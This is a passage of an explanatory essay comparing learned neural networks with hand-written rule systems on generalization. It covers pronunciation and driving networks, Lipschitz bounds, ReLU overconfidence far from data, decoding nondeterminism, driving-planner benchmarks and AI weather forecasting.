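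The networks did worse on new words. On another 439 words from the same child, the first network got 78 percent of the sounds right. A larger network scored 98 percent on 1,000 common words after training on them, then 77 percent on a dictionary of 20,012 words that included those 1,000. Five training passes through the dictionary raised its score to 90 percent, but by then it had trained on all the words.

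The network had clearly learned something general about English spelling. But with 77 percent of sounds correct, a six-letter word would come out entirely right only about 21 percent of the time (0.77⁶) if errors were independent. The true share may have been higher, since errors probably cluster in difficult words. Many errors were mild, such as confusing the "th" in "thesis" with the "th" in "these". However, the program always chose the speech sound closest to the network's output, so a listener got no warning that a word was a guess.

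The damage test did not measure how the network handles new words. It was good evidence for anyone worried about a failing chip, such as the one that caused the 1980 alert at NORAD. But the moonrise over Greenland was an unfamiliar input to working equipment, so the relevant results for that kind of failure are the ones on new words, though those words all came from ordinary English.

### A learned driver and a hand-built one

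DARPA paid for both sides of another comparison. Its Strategic Computing programme included the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which the defence company Martin Marietta built with hand-written vision software. According to a history by the Good Science Project, the vehicle's first demonstration, in 1985, went well, covering about 1,000 metres of road in about 1,000 seconds. Later, however, small changes in lighting, shadows or the state of the road made the vehicle behave very differently from one day to the next. The engineers had hoped one method would work in most situations, but they began to suspect they would need many special ones. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration roads but failed in a parking lot. This resembles Parnas's complaint about expert systems, although much of the vehicle's code processed images.

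*ALVINN* describes how Pomerleau, at Carnegie Mellon University and also with DARPA money, trained a neural network to steer. The network received a coarse 30-by-32-point camera image and a laser image showing how near objects were, and chose among 45 directions. Pomerleau generated 1,200 artificial pictures of roads with different positions, lighting and noise, and trained the network on the set 40 times. On new artificial pictures, it chose a direction within two steps of the correct one about 90 percent of the time.

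The network then drove a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather. Carnegie Mellon's hand-built software had recently driven the same course about as accurately at twice the speed, on a more powerful computer. But that software had taken many months of development and tuning, while the network trained in half an hour once Pomerleau had his picture generator.

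In good conditions, learning matched hand-built vision with much less effort. Changing light and shadow had caused the trouble for Martin Marietta, and Pomerleau wrote that he still had to test more extensively in different weather and light before he could make a fair comparison. He also reported that at forks in the road the network could favour two very different directions, and the steering would swing between them.

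Pomerleau also had to anticipate what kinds of picture the network would need, though choosing 1,200 pictures is much easier than writing a rule for each one. He warned that a network trained only on examples of accurate driving would not learn how to get back to the middle of the road after a mistake. Someone had to realise this and supply examples of recovery.

*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the next stage, in which the network learned from a human driver's steering in under five minutes. It learned this way to drive on paved and unpaved roads and on roads with several lanes. DARPA had wanted this kind of quick repair from expert systems, though somebody would still have to notice the problem and show the network what to do.

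### More common sense, typed in by hand

Douglas Lenat proposed nearly the opposite cure. In 1984, at a research consortium in Texas, he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat agreed that expert systems were brittle and thought the reason was that they had too little knowledge. A person in an unexpected situation falls back on more general knowledge or on an analogy with something quite different, but a program with a few hundred specialised rules can do neither. Lenat thought learning would work well only after people had supplied a large stock of knowledge, since new knowledge has to connect with what is already there.

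MYCIN's advice on cholera shows what he had in mind. The program lacked the fact that severe fluid loss can kill, which any doctor could have typed in. Denning, without naming Cyc, rejected a similar proposal to pool the rules of many expert systems in one database. He argued that no combination of known solutions would remove a blind spot that came from describing things in rules. His argument is convincing for immune diseases when nobody understood the immune system, but much less so for cholera, because people knew the missing fact and could state it. The harder question for Cyc was whether people could ever finish typing in all such facts.

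### Whose idea of similarity?

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two Berkeley professors, had long criticised rule-based AI. They believed that experts act on their experience of many past situations and do not follow rules. But in a 1988 essay they also criticised neural networks, objecting that a network generalizes according to its own kind of similarity, which may not be ours.

Suppose a program learns from two examples that 0 goes with 0 and 2 goes with 4. Given 3, it could double the input and answer 6, or square it and answer 9. Both rules fit the examples, and nothing in the examples makes either one the right generalization. More examples will rule out some rules, but others will always fit equally well and give different answers for some new case. People agree on how to generalize partly because they have similar bodies, needs and upbringings, which a network doesn't have.

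In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus called human-like generalization the problem then facing AI. They suggested training networks in stages, as people learn a skill, beginning with facts and rules. Their objection to networks was narrower than their criticism of expert systems. They accepted that a network may answer many new cases correctly, but said we cannot assume it will continue to do so just because its answers have matched ours so far.

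People often illustrate this with a story in which the army trains a network to tell photographs with tanks from photographs without them. The network classifies every photograph correctly, even those kept out of training, but fails in the field. Someone then notices that all the tank photographs were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

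Nobody has found a record of this experiment. *Detecting Tanks* notes that even the earliest known sources call it a "legend" or "possibly apocryphal", and that nobody from such a project has come forward. It mentions a 1964 paper by Kanal and Randall as a possible origin. In an email reproduced in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Ed Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks. He stood up afterwards, said that the two sets of pictures obviously came from a sunny day and a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had learned the difference in weather. If he remembered correctly, the story began as an objection from the audience, and someone later retold it as a result.

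The mistake in the story is still possible, and researchers have since documented real networks that rely on accidental cues. Testing on photographs held out of training would not have exposed the mistake, because those photographs came from the same two days. The learned rule for Phyllosticta leaf spot may be a real example from 1980, with rainfall as the accidental cue instead of sunshine.

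## Why does a trained network keep answering where a rule set stops?

Parnas also had an explanation for unreliable software that did not depend on anyone failing to foresee a case. In the first of his 1985 essays, on the mathematics that describes a machine, he argued that older engineering products behave continuously and programs do not. A neural network escapes part of this argument because it is a program that calculates a continuous function. But the continuity ends where the network's output is turned into a decision, and the function returns an answer for every input, including inputs unlike any in its training data.

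### No hidden surprises

The parts of an analog system, such as an amplifier, can take infinitely many values, and continuous functions describe their behavior. Parnas wrote that such a system "can contain no hidden surprises", because a small change in the input always causes a correspondingly small change in the output. An engineer who tests it at a few settings therefore knows roughly what it will do at the settings in between. Parnas added the condition that the engineer must make sure every component stays within its normal operating range.

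A discrete system jumps between separate states, so testing one state may reveal nothing about its neighbour. This did little harm before computers, when discrete systems had few enough states for people to test them all. Computer chips have vast numbers of states, but they consist largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. Software has far more states and few repeated parts. Parnas thought this difference was fundamental and that better technology would not remove it.

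A trained network is an awkward case for his scheme because it runs on digital hardware but consists mostly of continuous operations, such as multiplications, additions and simple curves. A chain of continuous functions is itself continuous. The popular ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so its graph has a corner at zero but is still continuous.

A small example shows what a network gains from this. A system has to sort things into class A or class B using one measurement, *x*, and its builders have examples with *x* between 2 and 8. The rule-based version is:

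- if 5 ≤ *x* ≤ 8, answer A
- if 2 ≤ *x* < 5, answer B
- otherwise, report "no rule applies"

The learned version has two fitted numbers, 2 and 5, in a formula for the probability of A:

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(*x* − 5)))

It answers A if p(A) is above one half and B if it is below.

| *x* | Rules | Learned score p(A) | Learned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.99 | B | 0.495 | B |
| 5.01 | A | 0.505 | A |
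| 5.5 | A | 0.731 | A |
| 7 | A | 0.982 | A |
| 20 | no rule applies | 0.9999999999999 | A |

Near the boundary, the learned score is more informative than the rules. Between 4.99 and 5.01, the rules switch from an unqualified B to an unqualified A, while the score moves by 0.01 and anyone who checks it can see that both cases are close calls. At 20, the rules are more informative.

### How small is a small change?

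A function is continuous if you can keep the change in its output as small as you like by making the change in its input small enough. The definition doesn't limit how small the input change may have to be. If the fitted 2 in the formula were 2,000, the function would still be continuous, but p(A) would rise from about two in a billion at 4.99 to about two in a billion short of 1 at 5.01, which is a jump to anyone who measures *x* to the nearest hundredth. So Parnas was asking for more than continuity when he wrote that the change in output would be "correspondingly" small.

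The Lipschitz constant measures what he needed. It is the smallest number *L* such that, for every pair of inputs *x* and *y*,

|f(*x*) − f(*y*)| ≤ *L* × |*x* − *y*|

The Lipschitz constant is the most the output can change per unit of input, which for a smooth curve is its steepest slope. The learned score is steepest at *x* = 5, where its slope is 0.5, so a change of 0.02 in *x* changes p(A) by at most 0.01. If the coefficient were 2,000 instead of 2, the constant would be 500.

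A small input difference could grow large in a deep network even if every layer is continuous and stretches differences only modestly, because the layers' constants multiply. If each of ten layers can stretch a difference threefold, the whole network might stretch it by a factor of 3^10 = 59,049, and an input difference of 0.001 could grow to 59 by the output.

Bounds of this kind are usually far too high, because a network reaches them only if every layer stretches the same difference as much as it can. For example, one layer might triple horizontal distances and divide vertical ones by three, and the next might do the opposite. Each has a constant of 3, so the product is 9, but together they leave every distance unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

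Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared this product with a lower bound, the steepest slope they could find at actual examples. For a toy network sorting points on a plane into three classes, the lower bound was 136 and the product 389. A search over a million points gave 144, much closer to the lower bound than to the product. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the two were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. Calculating the exact constant would settle such a gap, but the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general.

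Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, while limiting how much each layer could stretch a difference between inputs. With a bound below 10 for the whole network, a model with 145 million parameters correctly predicted 21 percent of the next tokens (words or pieces of words) in internet text, compared with 39.4 percent for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to raise the bound to 10^264. Their model still operated far from the worst case this bound allows, since the largest number inside it on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 inside the ordinary model.

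That is reassuring about the batch they measured, but it does not replace the guarantee Parnas's engineer had, which covered untested inputs. A bound of 10^264 is too large to guarantee anything useful, though smaller bounds can help. Newhouse and colleagues also compared two image classifiers that were each right about 45 percent of the time, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. When they altered the images to cause errors, the first classifier's probability for the correct class fell slowly, while the second's dropped sharply.

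No finite constant limits how steeply an ordinary transformer's output can change across all possible inputs. Its attention step, which lets each word's representation draw on the others, multiplies parts of the input by one another, so it can become steeper without limit, as the curve *x*² does. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains that the known upper bounds all require inputs of limited size. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a redesigned transformer whose output, for a fixed context, never changes by more than its query does. For the ordinary transformer, Parnas's condition applies almost unchanged. The assurance holds only within an operating range, and someone has to make sure the inputs stay there.

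### Where the jumps return

To act, the learned system has to turn p(A) into a choice between A and B. If it picks the more probable one, its answer switches abruptly at 5, exactly where the rules' answer does. Someone who sees only that answer gets no benefit from the smooth curve of p(A).

Any system that must choose A or B by a deadline faces the problem behind the jump at 5, so a cleverer design can't remove the jump, and hand-written rules aren't to blame for it. *Buridan's Principle*, written by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport in December 1984, explains why with the example of an ass between two bales of hay. If the ass's later position depends continuously on where it started, then from some starting positions it will still be between the bales when it starves. Lamport's general principle is that nothing can turn a continuously varying input into one of several separate decisions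 within a guaranteed time. A digital computer can always answer promptly once it rounds *x* to a limited number of digits, but the answer still has to change somewhere between one rounded value and the next.

Language models make such choices hundreds or thousands of times in one answer. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one and adds it to the input for the next step. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats that round slightly differently. The program always picked the highest-scoring token, so chance played no part. Across six models with between 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, the two formats produced different texts for 49 to 100 percent of prompts.

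They then looked at the gap between the two highest token scores for one small model. Where the texts diverged, the median gap was about 0.00001, and in 30 of 59 cases the two tokens were exactly tied. Where the texts agreed, the median was 5.9. So rounding had barely changed the network's scores, as one would hope of a continuous function, but it had changed the order of the top two. More precise arithmetic makes this rarer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one model's texts differed across hardware and software settings on over 90 percent of a set of mathematics problems in a 16-bit format, but on only 2.2 percent in a 32-bit one.

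Even with a single number format, a shared server can produce different texts from the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the company Thinking Machines asked a model 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When the company fixed the order, all 1,000 responses were identical.

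Both birthplaces are correct, and many such differences are harmless. When Du and colleagues had a model write programs, it produced the same text under the two number formats only 26 percent of the time, but the programs got the same test result 98 percent of the time. On mathematics problems, however, changing the format switched the same model's final answer between right and wrong for 19 percent of prompts.

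The consequences can grow when the model is an agent, meaning that a program carries out the actions the model chooses and feeds the results back to it. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a different word, which may only change the wording in a chat, can change an agent's database query or its decision to stop. A different query returns different information, which changes what the agent does next.

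*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much coding agents vary between runs of the same task. The study collected 60,000 runs on 500 software-repair tasks, repeating every task in every configuration. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. One agent solved 34.4 percent of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, and 15.5 percent all five times. That agent chose tokens partly at random, as agents usually do. With the random choice switched off, another agent's success rate still ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 percent across ten supposedly identical trials. Some of this variation may have come from the software the agents were using rather than the models.

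In Parnas's terms, such an agent is a hybrid system, with continuous parts and discrete switches. He thought engineers could verify many hybrid systems by applying continuous mathematics within each discrete state, provided there were few states. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce more than a billion different two-token sequences. Each step of the calculation is continuous, but a long answer or a chain of actions belongs to the category Parnas distrusted, with too many states to test and no assurance that neighbouring states lead to similar results.

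### What happens at 20

This does not explain the last row of the table. No example had *x* above 8, yet at *x* = 20 the learned score gives odds of more than ten trillion to one in favour of A.

The formula depends only on how far *x* lies from the boundary at 5 and on which side, so it doesn't account for where the data ended. Distance is a sensible measure of certainty among the examples, because the doubtful cases cluster around the boundary. But 20 is further from the boundary than any example was, so it receives a higher score than all of them. The probabilities of A and B must also add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "neither". The warning program had the same defect when the moon rose, because its only categories were attacks and noise.

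The rules give no answer at 20 because their author wrote an upper limit. If the first rule were instead "if *x* ≥ 5 then A", it would treat every example the same way, and a programmer might well prefer it because it is shorter. But at 20 it would answer A with no warning and no score for someone to question. MYCIN's rule for *Bacteroides* could misfire on a new species in the same way.

A programmer can just as easily make the reverse change by putting a check in front of the learned formula that reports "outside the data" whenever *x* is below 2 or above 8. Either kind of system can have such a check or lack one, so the failure at 20 is visible only if somebody designed the system to recognise the edge of its data.

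Writing the rule "5 ≤ *x* ≤ 8" requires choosing an upper limit, but a formula can be fitted without one and will then accept any number unless someone adds a range check. Such a check is also much harder to write for realistic inputs. Each image in Khromov and Singh's ResNet50 experiment consisted of 150,528 numbers. In a photograph of something entirely unfamiliar, every one of those numbers can be within its usual range, because it is their combination that is unfamiliar. Methods for detecting unfamiliar combinations exist, but they have to be added to the network and make errors of their own.

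In slides for a talk on AI in Montreal, Parnas (2018) wrote that people who build a device for others are responsible for knowing when it is trustworthy and telling users when it is not. He doubted that AI met these responsibilities. At 20, the original rule set gives users a crude warning, but the shortened rule and the learned score give none.

### Certainty far from the data

Much larger networks behave the same way as the formula with only two fitted numbers did at 20. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for classifiers built from ReLU units in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. If every number in almost any input is multiplied by a factor α, the network's confidence in one of the classes approaches 100 percent as α grows.

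The proof is short enough to follow:

1. Each ReLU unit is either passing its input on or returning zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network reduces to a linear formula plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, so they divide the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions.
2. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. As α grows, the input moves outward along a straight line, so after a limited number of crossings it enters a region that it never leaves.
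3. In that last region, the score of each class changes at a constant rate as α grows. One class has the highest rate, and its lead over the others eventually increases in proportion to α.
4. The usual final step, called softmax, turns scores into probabilities. With two classes, a lead of *d* gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)), which approaches 1 as *d* grows.

The worked example is the simplest case, with a score of 2(*x* − 5) for A and 0 for B.

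The theorem requires the network to be piecewise linear, which covers ReLU and a few similar units as well as most standard kinds of layer. Inputs must also be able to grow without limit. In each region, no two classes may respond to the input in exactly the same way, because if two tied for the highest rate, neither would outgrow the other. Hein and colleagues thought a normally trained network would hardly ever break this last condition. The word "almost" excludes only exceptional directions in which two classes tie.

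They pointed out that two common corrections do not help, and the example shows why. The first is to divide all the scores by a constant, called the temperature, to make the network less confident. A temperature of 10 lowers p(A) at *x* = 20 from near certainty to 95 percent. But it also lowers p(A) from 98 to 60 percent at *x* = 7, where there were data, and by *x* = 155 p(A) is back to thirteen nines. The second is to decline to answer when confidence is low. A system that answered only above 99 percent confidence would refuse at *x* = 7 and answer at *x* = 20.

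The theorem as stated does not apply to images, because pixel brightness has an upper limit. Hein and colleagues tested whether the mechanism still mattered for them. They brightened images of random noise until a network classified them with 99.9 percent confidence. The typical brightening factor ranged from 1.5, for a network trained on handwritten digits, to 28.1, for one trained on house numbers. Many of the brightened images had pixels outside the permitted range, so the researchers brought those pixels back into it. Each of the four networks still assigned confidence above 95 percent to at least 98.7 percent of the resulting images. Because the images were deliberately constructed, the test does not show how often a camera would produce one like them.

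The problem does not affect every learned system, either. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, an older design that compares each input with stored training examples, gives the classes nearly equal probabilities far from its data. A version of the example built this way would give each class a score that is highest in the middle of its own examples and falls with distance, say 4 × exp(−(*x* − 6.5)²) for A and 4 × exp(−(*x* − 3.5)²) for B. At 7 this gives A a probability of 96 percent. At 20 both scores are almost zero and the probability is 50 percent, which would at least be a reason to withhold an answer. The probability is also 50 percent at *x* = 5, where the evidence is evenly balanced, so a user could not tell from the number whether the system had conflicting evidence or none.

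Later work has extended the result and narrowed its importance. Many newer networks use a smoother unit called GELU, which is almost linear for large positive inputs and almost zero for large negative ones. Although a single unit levels off on one side, *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a GELU network's output kept growing in magnitude on both sides of the data. Presumably such a network contains some units that receive large positive inputs on one side and others that receive them on the other.

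Layer normalisation, which most language models use in some form, can stop the growth. It rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard average and spread. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) used a theory of infinitely wide networks to study networks that estimate a quantity. They proved that without normalisation, some training data make the average output grow without limit, but that one such layer anywhere in the network keeps the average output within a fixed bound for any training data. In experiments on ordinary networks, those without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, as the height program did, and those with it levelled off.

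The guarantee depends on how training proceeds, since Ziomek and colleagues also showed that some settings of a normalised network fit the data well but leave its output unbounded. A bounded output can still be badly wrong or far too confident. Even if a normalised classifier's lead for one class could never exceed 10, its confidence could reach 99.995 percent.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct challenge to the pessimistic view. The researchers tested networks on eight image and text datasets with increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs, and sketches of objects that the network had learned from photographs. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs tended to drift towards one constant answer, close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier,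 that guess gives each class a probability roughly equal to its share of the training data.

They traced this to the size of the signals inside the network. The later layers respond mainly to patterns that the training data produced. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns poorly, so their signals shrink from layer to layer until the network's constants determine most of the output. This need not contradict Hein and colleagues, because the two groups mostly studied different kinds of unfamiliarity. Multiplying an input by α makes its signals larger, whereas a sketch or a rotated digit has numbers of ordinary size in an unusual arrangement. A real system could receive either kind, such as a sensor reading far above any in its records, or readings of ordinary size from an object that isn't in those records.

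Whether the constant answer is cautious depends on the training data. In the worked example, equal numbers of As and Bs would make it 50 percent for each class. If nine out of ten examples had been A, it would be 90 percent A, even for an input that resembled neither class. Kang and colleagues found that some inputs, including images altered by an opponent, did not produce the drift toward the constant answer. They could not yet say exactly when one can rely on it.

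## Do learned systems handle natural variation better than hand-written ones?

A network that answers for every input has an advantage over a rule set only if it is usually right on the cases the rules don't cover. Many studies measure how often learned systems are right on varied inputs, but most don't test a hand-written system on the same task, so they don't show which kind copes better. Researchers have compared the two more or less directly in speech recognition, driving and weather forecasting. All three comparisons concern natural variation, meaning differences that arise in ordinary use, such as an accent, a badly parked van or an unusually hot day. In speech recognition, learned systems outperformed hand-written ones. In driving, hand-written planners beat learned ones for years and are still competitive. In weather forecasting, learned models now lead on most measures, after a dispute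 about extreme weather.

### Speech: one word, many sounds

The Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* divides speech recognition into three eras. Early systems either matched sounds against recorded templates or applied linguistic knowledge as rules. Statistical systems, which estimated how probable each match was, replaced them. Deep neural networks then replaced most of the older statistical methods.

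Probabilities helped speech recognisers handle differences in pronunciation. Many Americans pronounce the "t" in "water" much like a "d", so the word sounds like "wader". A rule that uses only the sound will get one of the two words wrong. A statistical recogniser gives each word a weight by multiplying how common the word is by how often people pronounce it that way. Suppose "water" is 200 times as common as "wader", and the d-like sound occurs in 80 percent of recordings of "water" and 95 percent of those of "wader". The weights are 200 × 0.80 = 160 and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95, so the probability of "water" is 160 / 160.95, or 99.4 percent. Nobody has to write a rule for each accent, because the percentages come from recordings.

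The usual statistical design, the hidden Markov model, handled timing similarly. It treats a word as a chain of short sounds and gives each one probabilities of continuing and of passing to the next. If a speaker draws out a vowel, the model stays in that part of the chain longer.

Researchers score speech recognisers by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Error rates fell several-fold by the mid-1990s, with better models and shared recordings for training and testing. That fall measures how much statistical systems improved, but not how much better they were than rule-based ones, because most systems in the shared tests were statistical by then. The statistical systems also still relied on hand-written pronunciation dictionaries. The main evidence against rules in speech is therefore that developers, who could have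 used either method, stopped using rules for the sounds themselves.

### Driving: rules that were hard to beat

A driving planner decides where a car should go over the next few seconds, once other software has located the road and the traffic. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners in nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In the closed-loop test, the planner controlled the car for 15 seconds, so its mistakes affected the rest of the drive. Planners could earn up to 100 points in each scene for progress, comfort and safe distances. Causing a collision or leaving the road usually reduced the score to zero.

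One of the rule-based planners was the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old. It keeps the car in the middle of its lane and sets the acceleration:

acceleration = *a* × (1 − (*v* / *v*₀)^δ − (*m* / *s*)²)

Here *a* is the maximum acceleration, *v* the current speed, *v*₀ the target speed, *s* the gap to the car in front and *m* a safety margin. People choose the exponent δ by hand. Suppose the maximum acceleration is 1 metre per second squared, the speed is 10 metres per second, the target is 15, the exponent is 4 and the margin is 20 metres. With a gap of 40 metres, the formula gives 1 − 0.20 − 0.25 = 0.55, so the car speeds up gently. With a gap of 20 metres, it gives −0.20, so the car slows down. This entirely hand-written formula covers every possible gap without anyone listing them.

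Dauner and colleagues built a stronger planner, PDM-Closed, around this formula. At each step it generates 15 paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each path for four seconds, on the assumption that everyone else keeps their present speed and direction, and picks the one with the best score. If even that path leads to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

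On 1,118 ordinary scenes with traffic that reacted to the car, PDM-Closed scored 92, the plain formula 77, and the best existing learned planner 72. But learned planners were much better at predicting what the human driver in the recording had done. A small network that Dauner and colleagues trained to predict this scored 86 on prediction, against 42 for PDM-Closed, but only 54 when it had to drive. Its small errors put the car in positions that were not in the recordings of good driving, where it made larger errors until it left the road. Pomerleau had warned about this problem in the 1980s.

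But the comparison favoured the rules in two ways. PDM-Closed chose its path using a score that closely resembled the benchmark's own. The simulated traffic followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a paper on the nuPlan benchmark, warned that this might give an unfair advantage to planners with the same assumptions.

In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) checked the second point by replacing the rule-driven traffic with a learned model that resembled recorded traffic more closely. On a set of hard scenes, PDM-Closed's score dropped from 75 to 67, while the learned Diffusion Planner's rose from 69 to 76. On a random set, PDM-Closed stayed ahead, 91 to 88. So some of the rule-based planner's lead came from other cars behaving in ways that matched its rules, but it was still slightly better on routine driving.

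### Crashed cars and closed lanes

How well a planner handles routine driving reveals little about how it handles cases nobody listed in advance. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) made a harder test, interPlan, by adding obstacles, traffic and new destinations to nuPlan scenes. It has 80 scenes, ten for each of eight types, including construction zones, crashed cars, jaywalkers and lane changes in heavy traffic. The planners had trained only on ordinary scenes.

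The hand-written planner, PDM-Closed, dropped from 92 to 42, and five learned planners scored between 4 and 25. Both kinds were brittle, and the learned ones were worse. The 42 overstates PDM-Closed's ability. It cannot change lanes, yet it scored 62 in each group of lane-change scenes for driving safely along the wrong lane. It scored zero at the crash sites, where it stopped behind the wreck, while one learned planner, DTPP, steered around some crashed cars.

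PDM-Closed failed many of these scenes because nobody had given it the manoeuvres they required. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new rule-based planner, RAD, to supply them. RAD considers neighbouring lanes, including lanes for oncoming traffic, and looks for a new route at every step. If the way is blocked, it reduces the penalty for driving on the wrong side of the road. This brought the score to 72. Engineers had extended XCON in much the same way. But RAD isn't purely hand-written, because some of its candidate paths come from clusters of recorded human drives. Its designers also knew what kinds of scene the test contained.

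*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combined rules with learning. PDM-Closed and a partly learned planner, FlowDrive*, each proposed a path. A hand-written check rejected any path that led to a predicted collision, and the program took the better of the remaining paths. Either planner alone scored zero at the crash sites, but the combination scored 30. On the 1,118 ordinary scenes, the combination caused 16 collisions with the check and 40 without it.

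A third approach uses no recordings of human driving. In reinforcement learning, a program practises in a simulator and receives points for good results. In self-play, the other cars run the same program. A planner trained this way makes its own mistakes during training and so practises recovering from them. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained such a planner, which performed about as well as PDM-Closed on interPlan.

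| Planner | How it was made | Score on interPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Best learned planners tested by Hallgarten and colleagues | Learned from recordings | 25 |
| LAD, by Ghosh and colleagues | Learned, with a language model | 40 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 42 |
| Planner by Distelzweig and colleagues | Learned by self-play | 42 |
| Mosaic | Hand-written and learned | 54 |
| RAD | Hand-written, plus paths from recordings | 72 |
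| RAD-LAD | RAD and LAD combined | 74 |

Self-play has since produced a better planner. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained one with no human demonstrations. It scored 94.2 on the ordinary scenes, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed, and they reported that it also scored highest on interPlan. But their simulator had generated construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalkers for it to practise on, and interPlan contains those types of scene, so the result shows excellent coverage of cases that people had thought of. Writing a program that places wrecked cars at random takes less work than writing rules for driving around them, and it yields far more variety, but a person still has to think of including wrecked cars.

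Self-play can also unintentionally leave a planner worse at handling cars that drive differently from it. Distelzweig and colleagues tested planners on 1,000 crowded, interactive scenes and 1,000 random scenes from Waymo's recordings, using eight kinds of simulated traffic. Their self-play planner beat PDM-Closed on the interactive scenes in all eight kinds, scoring 45 to 24 in the standard one. On the random scenes, each planner scored higher in four. The self-play planner caused almost no collisions among copies of itself but about ten times as many among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and further training didn't reliably reduce the difference. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), on planners meant for the streets of Tartu in Estonia, likewise describes policies that relied too much on other drivers' cooperation and disregarded stop signs.

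nuPlan and interPlan give every planner the exact position and speed of everything nearby. Real cars have to work these out from cameras and other sensors, and it was changes in light and shadow that had defeated DARPA's hand-written vehicle in the 1980s. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, therefore tested 16 textbook planners on the imperfect output of UniAD, a learned driving system from 2023. The perception stayed the same, and only the planner changed. Nine of the 16 did better than UniAD's own learned planner, and the best scored 41.8 to its 32.0. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenes, and the best textbook planner in 13. When another car swerved towards it, the textbook planner did no better, because it relied on UniAD's forecasts, which did not anticipate the swerve. A newer learned system scored 44.9 on the same scenes.

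The textbook planners could drive through these scenes only because a learned system had already turned the camera images into a list of objects. Hand-written methods remain competitive in driving where the input is a tidy description of the road. Variation is hardest to put into words when turning raw images into that description, and Look used the network for that step. All of these results come from simulators, which provide weaker evidence than the accident records of driverless cars in service.

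### Weather: is a record beyond the data?

Conventional weather forecasts come from hand-written programs that solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. These programs are quite unlike MYCIN, because the same equations apply to a breeze and a hurricane. *Beyond the record* (2026) says they "have no special boundary at a historical record". A learned weather model has only a few decades of past weather to learn from, so one would expect it to do well on ordinary days and badly on unprecedented ones.

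Learned models now do better than that on hurricanes. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reported that, on average, Google DeepMind's model predicts three days ahead as well as earlier models predicted two days ahead. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, September 2026) compared it with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 percent at five days, and their strength about as well. This is a demanding comparison because the official forecasters can consult both physics-based and learned models.

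Averages can conceal rare failures. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined Pangu-Weather, an earlier learned model, on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted the storms' paths better than the physics-based models overall, but worse for the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran the most direct test of extrapolation. They trained several versions of a learned model called FourCastNet. One was trained on all the past weather, one on data without cyclones of category 3 or above, and others on data without those strong cyclones in only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. They then tested each version on category 5 storms, the strongest. All versions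 forecast global weather about equally well, but the one trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast category 5 storms accurately, so it had not extrapolated from weaker storms to stronger ones. The versions trained without strong cyclones in one ocean still showed some skill at forecasting them there.

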